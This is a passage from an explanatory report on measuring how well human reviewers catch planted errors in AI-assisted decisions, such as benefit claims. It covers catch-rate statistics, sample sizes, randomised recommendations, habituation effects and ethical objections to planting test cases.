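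The record of opened passages helps to explain the misses. Suppose officers see 100 planted errors, each of which the cited passage would expose.

| Did the officer open the passage? | Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| No | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 57 | 57% |

Of the 43 missed errors, 34 are in cases where the officer never opened the passage, so this office should first try smaller caseloads or passages printed beside the claims. If most misses had come after the officer opened the passage, training or a different reviewer would be more promising. Officers may open passages mainly when they already suspect an error, so the comparison doesn't prove that opening passages helps them catch more.

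The catch rate also depends on how serious the planted errors are. Dong and colleagues planted ratings that differed from the AI's original by two, three or four points on a five-point scale. The raters disagreed with 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, or 44% overall. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. An office that compares two formats should therefore use equally serious errors in both.

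Dong and colleagues conclude that their raters often noticed a problem without acting on it, because the raters changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error. But the raters had given those ratings before seeing the AI's. A rater whose own rating was sound was right to keep it when the AI's was bad, so the low figure doesn't necessarily show a failure to act.

### How many planted errors are enough

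If officers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%. Luck plays a large part in a sample that small. A standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

[H + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

where H is the measured catch rate and n is the number of planted errors.

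| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

With 20 planted errors, the office can't tell reviewers who catch 60% of errors from reviewers who catch about 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats, it needs about 140 planted errors in each if the catch rates are 80% and 65%, and about 290 in each if they are 80% and 70%.

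If ten officers each received one planted error a day, they would reach the smaller target for both formats in about six weeks. By then each officer would have seen only 28 planted errors, too few to rank officers fairly. The results are therefore better suited to choosing formats and workloads than to disciplining individuals.

These numbers apply only if each error is a separate test. If ten officers each judge the same 14 errors, the office has 140 decisions but still knows little about whether officers would catch other errors. Differences between officers also add uncertainty when each officer sees only one format.

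### Decisions without a right answer

Some choices have no error to plant. The benefits office might check a claim with a home visit or a telephone interview and be content with either. To measure how much the software influences that choice, the office can randomise which option the software recommends and subtract:

influence = share choosing a visit when the software recommends a visit − share choosing a visit when it recommends a call

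Suppose officers choose a visit in 70 of 100 cases when the software recommends a visit, and in 40 of 100 when it recommends a call. The software's influence is the difference, 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43. The same calculation gave 72 points for the farm analysts. A third group of cases with no recommendation would show what officers choose on their own.

Outside researchers can seldom do this with real decisions. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the hiring experiment described earlier, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". Her team used AI-written résumés instead. An organisation already has its own cases, but it should randomise only between options that it would defend to the person affected. That rules out randomising whether to recommend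 refusing someone's benefit.

### Why a single test can mislead

A catch rate from the first week may not hold in the sixth month. Officers may learn where the system fails, come to trust it too much, or grow tired of its alerts and ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

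They separate several effects that a simple trial mixes together. The table gives invented results for week 12 of a trial in a benefits office.

| Group of officers | Correct decisions in week 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Got the AI for the first time in week 12 | 86% |
| Had the AI throughout | 78% |
| Had the AI for 11 weeks, then lost it | 75% |

The AI's immediate effect is a gain of 6 points (86 − 80). Habituation, the effect of having grown used to it, is a loss of 8 (78 − 86), so the overall effect is a loss of 2. An office that tested the system for one day would see only the gain of 6. The officers who lost the AI do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi would read as a loss of skill.

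Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all of these effects. It randomly assigns some officers to always have the AI and others to never have it, while the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. The design needs many officers, because the staggered groups leave fewer people for the main comparison. They support it with mathematics and simulations but haven't yet run it in a workplace. They assume that the system stays the same and gives a single recommendation, which excludes many language models.

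Randomly deciding in each case whether to show the AI's output is simpler, but it can give the wrong answer when habits build up. In one model, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. In a long trial that shows the output in half of cases, officers get half the exposure, so agreement rises by only about 10 points. The trial then overstates the catch rate in full use by about 10 points.

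The Dane County bail trial randomised case by case. Its researchers looked for effects that carried over from one decision to the next and found none. Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect such effects.

An office can reduce the problem by planting errors all year and comparing officers' early and later results. If the catch rate falls, Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out why before choosing a remedy. Retraining might help officers who have come to trust the system too much. If they have started to ignore it, showing its advice only where it tends to help may work better.

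### Objections to planted errors

Planting errors deceives reviewers. Dong and colleagues told their raters that the AI could be wrong but not that some of its ratings were deliberate fakes. An employer can be more open by telling officers that the queue contains test cases without saying which ones. Officers may then check more carefully than usual, which would inflate the results of a one-off test but matters less if the testing is permanent.

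A planted error could also hurt a real claimant if an officer approved it and the claimant received the refusal. Copies of closed cases with invented names avoid most of that risk, provided the software also stops every test case before a letter goes out. One test case in a queue of 100 still takes about 1% of an officer's day away from real claimants.

The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option to consider. The organisation gives deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. Unlike a planted error, which tests whether reviewers raise a sound objection, this tests whether they hold to one.

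Officers may learn to recognise the test cases, perhaps from old dates or a familiar style of mistake, and so catch the planted errors while still missing real ones. Planting new errors drawn from the system's recent failures makes the tests harder to recognise, and a record of real errors discovered later would help to show whether officers are recognising them anyway. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a record for AI companies, noting when each defect was discovered and what kind of human review the work had received. If officers catch 90% of planted errors while appeals keep exposing similar errors that they approved, the planted ones are too easy to spot. The record can't replace planted errors, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody discovers.

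Planted errors also change the reviewing they are used to measure. If an office adds 20 to a queue of 400 outputs with 20 real errors, the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 9.5%. Suppose the officer loses 60 minutes for each missed error, real or planted. Checking an output then saves 5.7 minutes on average instead of 3, so a 4-minute search through the file becomes worthwhile. The officer will catch more real errors too, but may stop searching once the office stops planting errors.
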